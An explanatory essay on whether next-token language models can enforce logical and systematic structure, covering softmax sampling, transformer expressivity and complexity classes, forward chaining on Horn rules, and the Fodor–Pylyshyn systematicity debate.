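# Whether autoregressive language models can enforce logical and systematic structure

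## How a next-token model works and what is in dispute

An autoregressive language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and a simple procedure then picks one. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini work this way. Developers train such a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions fit a very large body of text, without programming in the rules of logic.

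A logical rule holds whatever its variables stand for, without exception, and regardless of how often anyone has written down an instance of it. Researchers disagree about whether a system of learned probabilities can enforce such rules, and about what "can" means. It may mean that suitable weights exist, that training finds them, that the trained model nearly always obeys the rule, or that it never breaks it.

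### Tokens and the chain rule

The pieces of text are tokens. A token is usually a word or part of a word, and a model has a fixed vocabulary of them. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text equals a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose a text begins with "The" with probability 0.05, "cat" follows "The" with probability 0.01, and "sat" follows "The cat" with probability 0.2. The probability that a text begins with "The cat sat" is then 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.2, or one in ten thousand.

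This factorization is exact for every probability distribution over texts, including one that gives all its probability to valid proofs. So writing from left to right does not by itself exclude any logical structure. But computing the factors may be hard, and a language model has to approximate all of them using the same weights at every step.

Training fits that function to data. For each token in the training text, the penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, called the cross-entropy. The average has no separate term for following rules, so a rule affects the weights only through its effect on the training text. Developers of recent models add a stage of reinforcement learning, which rewards certain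 outputs and encourages the model to write out long reasoning before it answers.

### Softmax and the choice of a token

The model's raw output at each step is one score for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores a₁, a₂, … into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three words and the context is "The cat". If "sat" scores 4, "slept" scores 2 and "sang" scores 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1. Softmax divides each exponential by their sum, giving probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Because the exponential of a finite number is always above zero, softmax in exact arithmetic gives every token a probability above zero, however absurd the token would be at that point.

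A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "sat". Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Top-k and top-p sampling are compromises between the two. Top-k draws only from the k most probable tokens, and top-p only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. One can also divide all the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most probable tokens.

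The model is deterministic under greedy decoding. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, points out that if "sat" is the most probable word after "The cat", the prompts "The cat" and "The cat sat" must lead to the same text. With sampling, the same prompt can lead to different texts. If a rule allowed only "sat" in the example above, greedy decoding would always follow it, while plain sampling would break it about 13 times in 100, with the same weights and scores. A claim that a model follows a rule is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the decoding method.

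### Inside one forward pass

In nearly all current models, a transformer, a neural network design from 2017, computes the scores. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) describe its parts in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer takes in one vector per position and, in two steps, computes a new vector for each position.

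The first step is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at each position i the layer computes three others by multiplying with learned matrices: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It compares queries with keys, turns the results into weights by softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values:

sᵢⱼ = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d, where d is the length of the key vectors

αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

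result at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

If the query at "sat" matches the key at "cat" much better than any other, nearly all the weight goes to "cat", and the position of "sat" receives information about who sat. In a text generator, each position uses information only from itself and earlier positions. A layer runs several such comparisons in parallel, called attention heads. Each head has its own matrices, and the layer adds the heads' results to the incoming vector.

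The second step is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector y by a learned matrix, adds a constant vector, replaces negative entries with zero, then multiplies by a second learned matrix and adds a second constant vector: W₂ max(0, W₁y + b₁) + b₂. The layer adds the result to y. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into scores for the next token. One run through the whole model, called a forward pass, produces one next-token distribution.

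Designers fix the number of layers in a transformer before training, so a prompt of a hundred thousand tokens passes through as many layers as a prompt of ten. The longer prompt gets more computation, but the extra computation runs in parallel at more positions and adds no sequential steps. Theorists therefore compare the transformer with circuits of constant depth, as the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) explains.

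Complexity theory concerns how the required resources grow as inputs grow, so it idealises models by treating input length as unlimited. A real model has a maximum input length, which may be 256,000 tokens, and a finite table could in principle list the right answer to every input up to that length.

### A small set of rules

A Horn rule, named after the logician Alfred Horn, has any number of premises and a single conclusion, in the form "if A and B and … then C". Here are five such rules about a water tank.

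1. If the pump runs and the valve is open, water flows.
2. If water flows, the tank fills.
3. If the valve is open, the drain is shut.
4. If the tank fills and the drain is shut, the float rises.
5. If the float rises and the alarm is armed, the siren sounds.

The pump runs and the valve is open. Does it follow that the float rises? Does it follow that the siren sounds?

Forward chaining settles both questions. It finds the rules whose premises are all known facts, adds their conclusions to the facts, and repeats. In the first round, rules 1 and 3 apply, so water flows and the drain is shut. In the second round, rule 2 applies, so the tank fills. In the third round, both premises of rule 4 are known, so the float rises. In the fourth round, only rule 5 is left, and its premise that the alarm is armed is not a known fact. The procedure stops because it has no new facts to add. It follows from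 the rules that the float rises, but it does not follow that the siren sounds.

A statement that does not follow from the facts and rules may still be true. For example, someone may have armed the alarm without telling us. But the siren does not follow, because all five rules and both given facts hold in a situation where the six given and derived statements are true, the alarm is not armed and the siren is silent. The same reasoning works for any set of Horn rules, so forward chaining reaches a statement exactly when it is true in every situation that satisfies the facts and the rules. The order in which the rules are applied does not change the final set of statements. The procedure always ends, because every round except the last adds at least one statement and the rules mention only finitely many.

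We can pose the problem to a language model by writing the facts, the rules and the question as text and looking at the probability that the next token is "yes". If the model answers immediately, it has a single forward pass for the whole derivation. It can also write a chain of thought first, such as "water flows, the drain is shut", in which each sentence becomes part of the input for the next step. The tank needs three productive rounds, but it is easy to write rule sets that need three thousand, while the model's number of layers stays the same. This mismatch does not yet prove anything, because one layer need not correspond to one round and some rule sets have shortcuts. Turning it into a theorem requires a measure of how hard problems are.

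### Complexity classes

A circuit passes input bits through gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, and an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is. A NOT gate flips its input, and a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1. The size of a circuit is the number of its gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so solving a problem for inputs of every length requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. A simple procedure must be able to construct every circuit in the family. "Polynomial" means bounded by a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

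| Class | What solves the problems in it | Example problem |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Circuits of constant depth and polynomial size, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Does at least one rule have all its premises among the facts? |
| TC0 | The same circuits with majority gates added | Are more than half of the input bits 1? |
| NC1 | Circuits of polynomial size, with depth proportional to log n and a bounded number of inputs per gate | After a long series of swaps among five cups, where is each cup? |
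| L (logarithmic space) | Programs whose working memory grows only as log n | Does a statement follow, if every rule has one premise and no two rules share a premise? |
| P | Programs whose running time is polynomial | Does a statement follow from any given facts and Horn rules? |
| NP | Programs that check a proposed solution in polynomial time | Can a given logical formula be made true? |

The AC0 example is one round of forward chaining. The input is a table of bits that encodes the facts and rules. For each rule, one AND gate checks that every statement is either already a fact or not a premise of that rule, and an OR gate combines the rules. The circuit's depth does not depend on the number of rules. Any fixed number of rounds also fits into AC0, because the circuits can be stacked. If the number of rounds grows with the input, the depth of the stack grows too, and this construction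 no longer fits into AC0.

Majority gates allow counting. *The Role of Logic and Automata in Understanding Transformers* (2025) describes TC0 as covering the standard arithmetic operations, including addition and multiplication. The cup problem differs because each swap acts on the result of all earlier swaps. A circuit in NC1 combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, so a thousand swaps take about ten levels. The same method works for every regular language, meaning any yes-or-no question that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can answer in one left-to-right reading. Nobody knows whether TC0 contains every regular language.

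With logarithmic memory, a program can store little more than the name of one statement and a step counter. For a million statements, a name takes 20 bits. This is enough memory to follow a chain of one-premise rules in which each statement leads to at most one other, but not obviously enough for rule 4, which combines two separate lines of derivation. Questions about general Horn rules are in P because forward chaining answers them in polynomial time. They are also among the hardest problems in P, since a simple translation, found in textbooks, turns any problem in P into a question about Horn rules. If TC0 circuits could answer every such question, TC0 and P would be the same class.

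NP becomes relevant once rules can have conclusions like "B or C", because forward chaining then has to branch, and the branches multiply. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each an OR of three variables or their negations. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, reports an algorithm from OpenAI that solves 3-SAT faster than most of the field had thought possible, though its running time still grows faster than any polynomial.

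The classes form a chain:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ P ⊆ NP

The first sign means "is contained in and smaller than", and it is the only step in the chain that anyone has proved strict. Majority and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd) are both in TC0 and provably not in AC0. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) traces the parity result to 1984. Equality remains possible at every other step. *Rethinking Transformers in Solving POMDPs* (2024) describes TC0 ≠ NC1 as a common conjecture, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that even whether TC0 = P is open.

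A proof that some kind of transformer stays inside TC0 shows that it cannot handle all Horn rules only on the assumption that TC0 and P differ. Nearly every theorist believes they do, but this is unproven, and the burst of computer-generated mathematics in late 2026 has done little to change that. In November Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, a counterpart of P ≠ NP for computations that only add and multiply. Fortnow judged in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, and he still counted P versus NP as open on 3 December in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026).

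### The dispute

Højer, a computer scientist at the IT University of Copenhagen, writes that "it is not known whether LMs can — in principle — enforce any logical structures", and cites a 2024 paper by Peng and colleagues as evidence that they cannot. On this view, the apparent logic of a model's output is a regularity the model learned from its data. Others point to proofs, collected by Kolaitis and Sengupta, that a transformer with no limit on its intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Such a transformer can therefore carry out any computation, including forward chaining.

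Both sides can be citing correct results. Højer relies on limits that hold for transformers of restricted size with few or no intermediate tokens, and on the fact that the training objective does not force the output to follow any rule. The Turing machine proofs assume weights chosen by hand and as many intermediate tokens as the computation needs, and they do not show that training would ever produce such weights.

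## What it means for a model to enforce a rule

"Enforce" can mean four things. A rule is expressible if some setting of the weights computes it, and learnable if ordinary training on realistic data reaches such a setting. A trained model is reliable if it follows the rule with probability at least 1 − δ on the cases in question, where δ is a small tolerance. The rule is guaranteed if every output that breaks it has probability zero.

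The simplest rule to try these on is modus ponens, which concludes "B" from "if A then B" and "A". It is a single application of a Horn rule with one premise. A transformer can express it with only two attention layers. The first attaches to each conclusion a record of its premise, and the second looks up the conclusion whose premise matches the stated fact. The water tank example needs several such steps, some with two premises.

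| Sense | Modus ponens | Rule sets like the tank's | What would establish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressible | Some weights give B for every A and B | Some weights answer every such question correctly | A construction of the weights |
| Learnable | Training reaches such weights | The same | A training run that succeeds |
| Reliable | The trained model gives B in, say, 99% of new cases | It is right on 99% of new rule sets | A test on a random sample of cases |
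| Guaranteed | It cannot give anything but B | It cannot answer that the siren sounds | A proof about the weights and the decoding method |

A correct answer about the tank is weak evidence for any of these. A model may give that answer because texts about filling tanks often mention rising floats. To test for the rule, an experimenter has to vary the names, the wording and the number of rules.

### Where the four senses come apart

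A model can fail to learn a rule that it is able to express. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* (2020) describes networks trained on an artificial language in which words had consistent meanings, so a fully systematic solution was available. The networks scored well overall, but they generalised in ways that let a word's meaning vary between contexts. Different training might have produced the systematic solution.

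A trained model may not follow a rule reliably even if the rule is learnable. ArthurChiao (2023), in *[译] GPT 是如何工作的*, translated a demonstration by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy into Chinese. Karpathy trained a tiny transformer with two tokens, 0 and 1, and a context length of three tokens. In the training sequence, 111101111011110, 1 always follows 101. After 50 training steps, the model gave 1 a probability of 79% after 101, and further training would have brought this closer to 100%. In a printed sample of 20 new tokens, the model had to continue 101 five times and got it wrong once.

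More training does not always close the gap, because the result also depends on the choice of training data. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) re-examines a network that Lake and Baroni presented as systematic in 2023. Even slight changes to the distribution of its training data could lead to "blatantly non-systematic models".

A model can also follow a rule reliably without being guaranteed to, and tokenization gives a clear example. A tokenizer always cuts the same string in the same way. GPT-2's tokenizer turns "the" into one token, never into "t" followed by "he", so the training data never breaks this rule. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (Vieira, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that models still give some probability to the wrong cuts. If Z is the probability that a whole generated text obeys the rule, then excluding all other texts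 improves the model's fit by −log₂ Z bits per text. For Llama 3.1 8B the improvement was 1.4 bits, which makes Z about 0.38. By that estimate, roughly six in ten texts sampled from the model break the rule somewhere, even though the chance of a wrong cut at any one token is usually tiny.

The same experiment shows how much reliability depends on "the cases in question". On human-written sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard test set, the 8-billion-weight model lost less than 0.1 bits per sentence to forbidden tokens, which corresponds to a typical chance of more than 90% of getting through a sentence without one. On Wikipedia passages, which are longer, it lost 2.4 bits per passage, which corresponds to a chance of about 19%.

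### Sampling and the softmax

Vieira and colleagues' result is no accident of training. It follows from the softmax, which gives every token a probability above zero. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most R and the vocabulary has V tokens, then

p(token i) ≥ exp(−R) / V

for every token i, including the forbidden ones. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models*, proved that the vectors inside a transformer stay within a bounded region however long the text is. One value of R therefore serves for all contexts. They used this to prove that a transformer that samples its tokens will end its text sooner or later with probability one, because the end marker never becomes too improbable. The same reasoning applies to any other token. If a forbidden token has probability at least c at every step, the chance of avoiding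 it for n steps is at most (1 − c)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

So no amount of training can make a plain softmax model guarantee a rule when it samples. But the bound can be extremely small, about 4 × 10⁻²³ with R = 40 and a vocabulary of 100,000. A service that wrote a trillion tokens a day would produce a token of that probability about once in 65 million years. The Llama figures matter more in practice because they show how far above the bound a real model can be.

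There are two exceptions. Du and colleagues note that their proof does not cover models that replace softmax with a function that can output exact zeros. Rounding can also produce zeros, because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic turns an exponential below about e⁻¹⁰⁴ into zero. Such a zero depends on the gap between two scores, and that gap need not reflect a logical rule.

### What greedy and truncated decoding change

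Greedy decoding always picks the token with the top score, so for a given prompt it either follows a rule every time or breaks it every time. It follows the rule when a correct token has the top score, as with "sat" after "The cat". But if a model gave the correct answer "yes" a probability of 0.49 and "no" 0.51 when asked whether the float rises, greedy decoding would be wrong every time. Guaranteeing the rule would require proving that a correct token has the top score in every context that can arise.

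Such proofs exist for some rules and some weights. *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020) studies recurrent networks, an older kind of autoregressive model that reads one token at a time and updates a memory of fixed size. The rule is that brackets of several kinds must match, with nesting only up to a fixed depth. The paper constructs weights that give every legal next token a probability above a threshold and every illegal one a probability below it. Discarding the tokens below the threshold makes the network generate exactly the strings that follow the rule. This guarantee holds with an ordinary softmax, but it requires both the constructed weights and the truncation. The proof does not show whether training would find those weights.

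With a trained model, nobody knows in advance that a probability threshold will separate legal from illegal tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) gives a condition that proves a token is possible in the true distribution. A fixed cutoff on the model's probabilities can discard tokens that meet this condition, so it can remove correct continuations along with wrong ones. Developers can instead check each token against the rule and block the illegal ones, as Vieira and colleagues did for tokenization.

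Greedy decoding also makes many outputs impossible, and these can include correct ones. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* proves that the longest sequences a transformer can output for some prompt grow only linearly with the length of the prompt. Beyond a critical length, the share of sequences that any prompt can produce falls exponentially. These limits can apply only to deterministic decoding, since full sampling can produce every sequence. The paper uses them to explain why models fail to copy long sequences, where the correct output is unreachable.

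### Two tolerances

Højer proposes two measures of how closely a model follows logic. He writes κ(y | x) for the probability that the model gives to y after the context x. For a set T of changes to the text that preserve its logic, a model is approximately transformation-invariant if, for every change t in T,

TV( κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x)) ) ≤ ε

TV is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. For a rule of inference r, the model has inferential invariance if

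κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

for every pair (x, y) in which r leads from x to y, and if this still holds after the changes in T.

To measure ε on the tank, an experimenter could put the five rules in a different order and ask again whether the float rises. If "yes" drops from 0.97 to 0.91 and "no" rises from 0.03 to 0.09, the distance is 0.06. The largest distance over many prompts and orders is a lower bound on ε, because an untested order could give a larger distance. *Probing Linguistic Systematicity* used a similar method for classifiers, starting from an item that the network classifies correctly and applying a change that a systematic network should be able to handle.

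To measure δ, the experimenter would collect prompts for which the rule determines the correct answer and record the probability the model assigns to that answer. The lowest value found gives 1 − δ. The definition requires this to hold for every pair, which a finite test cannot establish. A test of 3,000 random cases without a failure shows only that the failure rate on cases of that kind is probably below 0.1%.

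If the model gives the same correct answer a probability of at least 1 − δ both before and after a change, the two distributions overlap by at least 1 − δ, so their distance is at most δ. The converse fails because a model that answers "yes" to everything has ε = 0 without following any rule.

That model would also score perfectly on δ if the test contained only conclusions that follow, so the test has to include questions like the one about the siren. The prompt also has to single out one answer. After the first round on the tank, both "water flows" and "the drain is shut" follow, and a model cannot give both a probability of 0.99 as its next statement. If a change renames the answer, the distributions before and after should differ, so the experimenter has to translate the names back before comparing them.

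### The Markov-chain argument

Højer, who presented the paper at a workshop of the EurIPS conference in December 2025, does not report measurements of ε or δ. He gives a general argument that a language model's logic is only apparent:

1. A model with a finite context is a finite-order Markov chain, meaning that the probabilities for the next token depend only on a fixed number of preceding tokens.
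2. Its training objective rewards matching the data and does not enforce logical invariance.
3. So any logic the model shows is a regularity of the data.

An autoregressive language model with a finite context window is a Markov chain, as Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) showed in detail in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*. Each possible context is a state, so a model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states. Each step adds a token and, once the context is full, drops the oldest. They proved that the chain can reach any full context from any other, and that the probabilities of its states eventually stop depending on the prompt. If a model kept sampling forever, the rules in its prompt would therefore eventually stop affecting its output.

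How soon this happens depends on the temperature. Zekri and colleagues trained a toy model on digits that followed an exact rule based on the sum of the previous three. The chain settled after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and 30 at temperature 2, but it had not settled after a million steps at temperature 0.2. The theoretical bound is almost uninformative for a large model because it depends on the probability of the least likely transition between full contexts, and GPT-3 has more than 10⁹⁰⁰⁰ such contexts.

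But a Markov chain can still follow rules. Any computer with finite memory is a finite-state process too, including one that runs a theorem prover. Karpathy makes this comparison in his demonstration, noting that each state of a computer leads to one next state with probability 100%. In the tank example, the rules mention eight statements, each either known or not yet known, so there are 2⁸ = 256 states. If each step is one round of forward chaining, the result is a Markov chain that follows all five rules without exception. From the state in which only the pump and the valve are known, it moves in three steps to the state with six known statements and stays there.

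A finite context does limit how far back a model can look. *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws* (2026) studies an artificial language in which each text describes a tree that must satisfy a strict colouring rule. It proves that models with a short context and no intermediate reasoning typically produce invalid trees, and it has a positive result for a model that reasons. The blog post *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, an earlier statement of the Markov-chain view, distinguishes a single forward pass from the system that results when the model keeps adding tokens to its own context, and calls the latter "practically Turing-complete". Højer's tolerances apply to one step of the chain, so a model that does badly on them when it answers at once could still reach the right answer after writing out a derivation.

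Training a model to match its data also pushes it to follow any rule the data never break, because any probability it gives to violations worsens its fit, as Vieira and colleagues' −log₂ Z shows. This pressure weakens as violations become rare, and it does not reach contexts unlike any in the data. The context 000 never occurred in the training data for Karpathy's model, yet the trained model favoured 1 over 0 there by about three to one, an effect of its design and starting weights. Almost every possible long context is likewise absent from a model's data. GPT-3's training data had about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens, while the table of its possible transitions has about 10⁹⁶³² entries.

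The premise is also out of date for models trained further with reinforcement learning. Kempt and Lavie (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, describe training with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the final answer or the intermediate steps and the model receives a reward if they are correct. This objective rewards correct inference, but only on the training problems, and a reward for the final answer alone can also reinforce a faulty derivation that happens to reach the correct answer.

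Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow in any damaging sense. A trained model gets its logic from its data, just as a student can get logic from a textbook. This is an objection only if "a regularity of the data" means a surface pattern, such as which words tend to occur together. Surface patterns are not enough to predict some data well. Suppose a training set consists of tank puzzles with randomly generated rules and correct answers. A model that keeps predicting the answers to new puzzles must be computing what follows from the rules, or something equivalent on those puzzles. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* makes the related point, from the theory of optimal prediction, that a good predictor needs more structure than the process that generated the data, because it must also track what can be inferred from the observed tokens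 about that process's hidden state.

There seems to be no published reply to Højer, but others have answered similar arguments. Kempt and Lavie hold that imitating the process of thinking aloud, testing the results and revising them is a form of reasoning, though a brittle one that lacks grounding and common sense. Hussain, Mata and Wulff, in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, object to people who call models "just" next-token predictors without specifying which capacity the models lack. Højer does specify it, since ε and δ define what a model would have to achieve. But whether a particular model achieves it has to be measured and cannot be deduced from the Markov property.

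Højer's more modest claim that reasoning-like output comes "without any guarantees of logical consistency" still holds. Training a model to predict text or to earn rewards on a finite set of problems does not force it to follow a rule in every context, and sampling from a softmax rules out a guarantee. The Markov argument has no bearing on his stronger doubt, which is about what a model can express and rests on the paper by Peng and colleagues.

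## Systematicity and the argument that neural networks do not explain it

The suspicion that logic learned from data is only a regularity of the data is older than language models. In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised it against connectionism, which tries to explain the mind with networks of simple units whose connections change with experience. Their paper, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, granted that such networks can behave as if they followed rules. It denied that networks explain systematicity, the property that human abilities are linked, so that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John".

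### The argument of 1988

In outline, the argument runs:

1. Human abilities to think and understand come in structurally related families.
2. A symbolic system predicts these families, because it operates on the parts of structured representations.
3. A connectionist network permits the families but does not predict them.
4. So the mind, at the level where its states represent things, is not a connectionist network.

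Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing a native speaker with someone who has memorised part of a phrase book. The memoriser may know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can also say the other. Vocabulary, by contrast, is learned piecemeal, so a person may know the word "cat" and never have heard of a deciduous conifer. Fodor and Pylyshyn also claim that thought is systematic and, with less confidence, that animals are too. If animals were not systematic, it should be common to find one that can learn to choose the picture where the square is larger than the triangle but can never learn the reverse. They were "prepared to bet" that such animals are not common.

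Inference is the case of systematicity closest to logical rules. "P and Q" entails P, and so does "P and Q and R". According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, nobody can make one of these inferences but not the other. They allow exceptions where two inferences have the same form but one is much longer.

The second premise is that a symbolic system stores a complex thought as a structure made up of representations of its parts. Its representation of "John loves the girl" contains representations of John, of loving and of the girl. The same parts and rule of arrangement also yield "the girl loves John". Likewise, a single operation that detaches one part of a conjunction works on both "P and Q" and "P and Q and R".

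To illustrate the third premise, Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a network with one node for "P and Q", another for "P and Q and R" and a third for P. Training can strengthen the connection from either of the first two nodes to the third. But the labels are only for human readers, and nothing inside the network relates the first node to the second. A network could therefore infer P from conjunctions with three or five parts but not from those with two or four. A connectionist might simply stipulate that all networks in brains are systematic, but Fodor and Pylyshyn answer that one must also "specify a mechanism that is able to enforce the stipulation".

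Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of why minds with gaps in their systematicity do not occur. A guarantee that one model is systematic would not be enough, because it would not explain why training produced that model's weights instead of weights that leave such gaps.

### Compositionality, productivity and generalisation

Three other properties are easy to confuse with systematicity. The water tank rules show the differences.

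| Property | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Abilities with related contents come together | Whoever can apply "if the tank fills, the float rises" can also apply "if the float rises, the tank fills" |
| Compositionality | A part means the same wherever it occurs | "The tank fills" means the same as the conclusion of rule 2 and as a premise of rule 4 |
| Productivity | There is no fixed limit on what the system can represent | The system can handle rule sets and derivations of any length |
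| Good generalisation | The system succeeds on new cases | It answers correctly about rule sets that were not in its training data |

Systematicity depends on compositionality. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only because "slower than" means the same thing each time. Words in idioms don't keep their usual meanings, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket".

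Productivity is a stronger assumption than systematicity, and Fodor and Pylyshyn chose not to rest their case on it because many connectionists rejected it. They still argued that networks cannot be productive, because adding memory to a network means adding units, which changes the network itself. This objection does not apply straightforwardly to a transformer, whose context can grow up to its maximum length while the weights stay the same.

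A system can also fail to recombine what it knows on problems of familiar length. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained seven transformers to find a series of moves that turns one 6 × 6 grid of digits into another. The largest solved 79.6% of ordinary new puzzles but only 55.3% of a set built so that the effects of different moves often cancelled or hid one another. The gap remained when the solutions were no longer than those in training. Solving these puzzles also requires searching for the right moves, so they test more than systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense.

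### A language with four sentences

Even perfect generalisation would not show that a network explains systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas, in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, imagine a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. If a and b are people and R means "loves", these sentences cover every combination of who loves whom, including each person loving themselves. A network could store the four sentences as a lookup table without ever making a mistake, and a table may well be the most efficient way to store such a small language. But if every speaker turned out to have exactly these four sentences, the table would not explain why, because a lookup table could just as easily contain only three of them.

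If a system stores its sentences as a list, its language can be any of the 15 non-empty selections from aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb, and four of those selections contain aRb without bRa. If the system instead has a stock of names and one rule that allows any name on either side of R, the names a and b give only three possible languages: aRa alone, bRb alone, or all four sentences. None of these contains aRb without bRa, so the system needs no separate requirement that the two go together.

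The obvious objection is that the result depends on which symbolic system one picks. If the rule draws on one set of names for the left side of R and another for the right, there are nine possible languages, and three of them contain aRb without bRa, even though the system is fully symbolic. English has separate sets for its pronouns, since "she saw him" is a sentence and "him saw she" is not.

Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this, which is why they say that symbolic systems are systematic "by default". A system with two stocks is more complicated, so anyone who proposes one must justify the added complexity. Not everyone found this argument satisfying. In 2014 Steven Phillips and William Wilson used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to identify the symbolic systems that have to be systematic.

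The concession weakens the original argument, in which systematicity was supposed to follow from symbols, while networks merely permitted it. Both now permit gaps in systematicity, though a symbolic system needs extra machinery to produce them and a network does not. What counts as extra depends on how one builds the system. For a network that learns, the corresponding question is which solutions training tends to reach, and comparing grammars cannot answer it.

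### Roles and fillers

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky accepted that systematicity needs an explanation and set out to supply one with networks. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, says that this work "began as a response" to Fodor and Pylyshyn. His method treats a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In "John loves Mary", John fills the role of lover and Mary the role of loved. Every filler f and every role r has its own pattern of activity, which is a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. This operation is the tensor product, written f ⊗ r. The pattern for the whole structure is the sum of its bindings:

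s = Σ f ⊗ r

Take John = (1, 2), Mary = (3, 1), lover = (1, 1) and loved = (1, −1). Each binding is then a grid of four numbers:

- John ⊗ lover has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2).
- Mary ⊗ loved has the rows (3, −3) and (1, −1).
- Their sum, which represents "John loves Mary", has the rows (4, −2) and (3, 1).

Swapping the two people gives the rows (4, 2) and (3, −1), so the network can distinguish "Mary loves John" from "John loves Mary". The lover in "John loves Mary" can be recovered by multiplying each of that sentence's rows by the lover pattern, entry by entry, then adding the products and halving the sum. The first row gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and the second gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2, which together form the pattern for John. The same steps with the loved pattern give (3, 1), the pattern for Mary.

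All four numbers in the grid carry both bindings at once, so no single number stands for John or for being the lover, but the parts can still be recovered exactly. Smolensky explains in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* that this works whenever the role patterns are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Patterns of two numbers allow only two independent roles, so adding a role for the verb would require longer patterns. As a network adds more roles than can have independent patterns, the fillers it recovers gradually become less accurate.

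This undermines the picture of a network as a set of unrelated nodes. A network with patterns for John, Mary, lover and loved, and with the binding operation, can represent both "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Chater and Oaksford (1990) made a similar point without the mathematics. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, they objected that connectionists had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps.

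### Possible, necessary or merely implemented

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had shown that a network can be systematic but had not explained why systematicity is necessary. They argued that one could just as easily wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent some unrelated zSq.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993), found it beside the point that a network with different wiring might not be systematic. The same is true of a brain, he notes, and nobody concludes that human systematicity is an accident. A complete explanation would name a property that makes a network systematic, and then show that development from any reasonable starting state and environment leads to a network with that property. He thought that connectionists had the first part but lacked the second. For a trained language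 model, the second part would explain why training on realistic data produces systematic weights.

Chalmers also found a flaw in the original argument. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with networks that use one node per concept, then state almost in passing that spreading a concept over many nodes changes nothing. If that were right, no network could have a compositional semantics. But they agreed, as did everyone else in the debate, that a network can implement a symbolic computer, and such a network does have a compositional semantics. So the step from single nodes to distributed patterns must fail.

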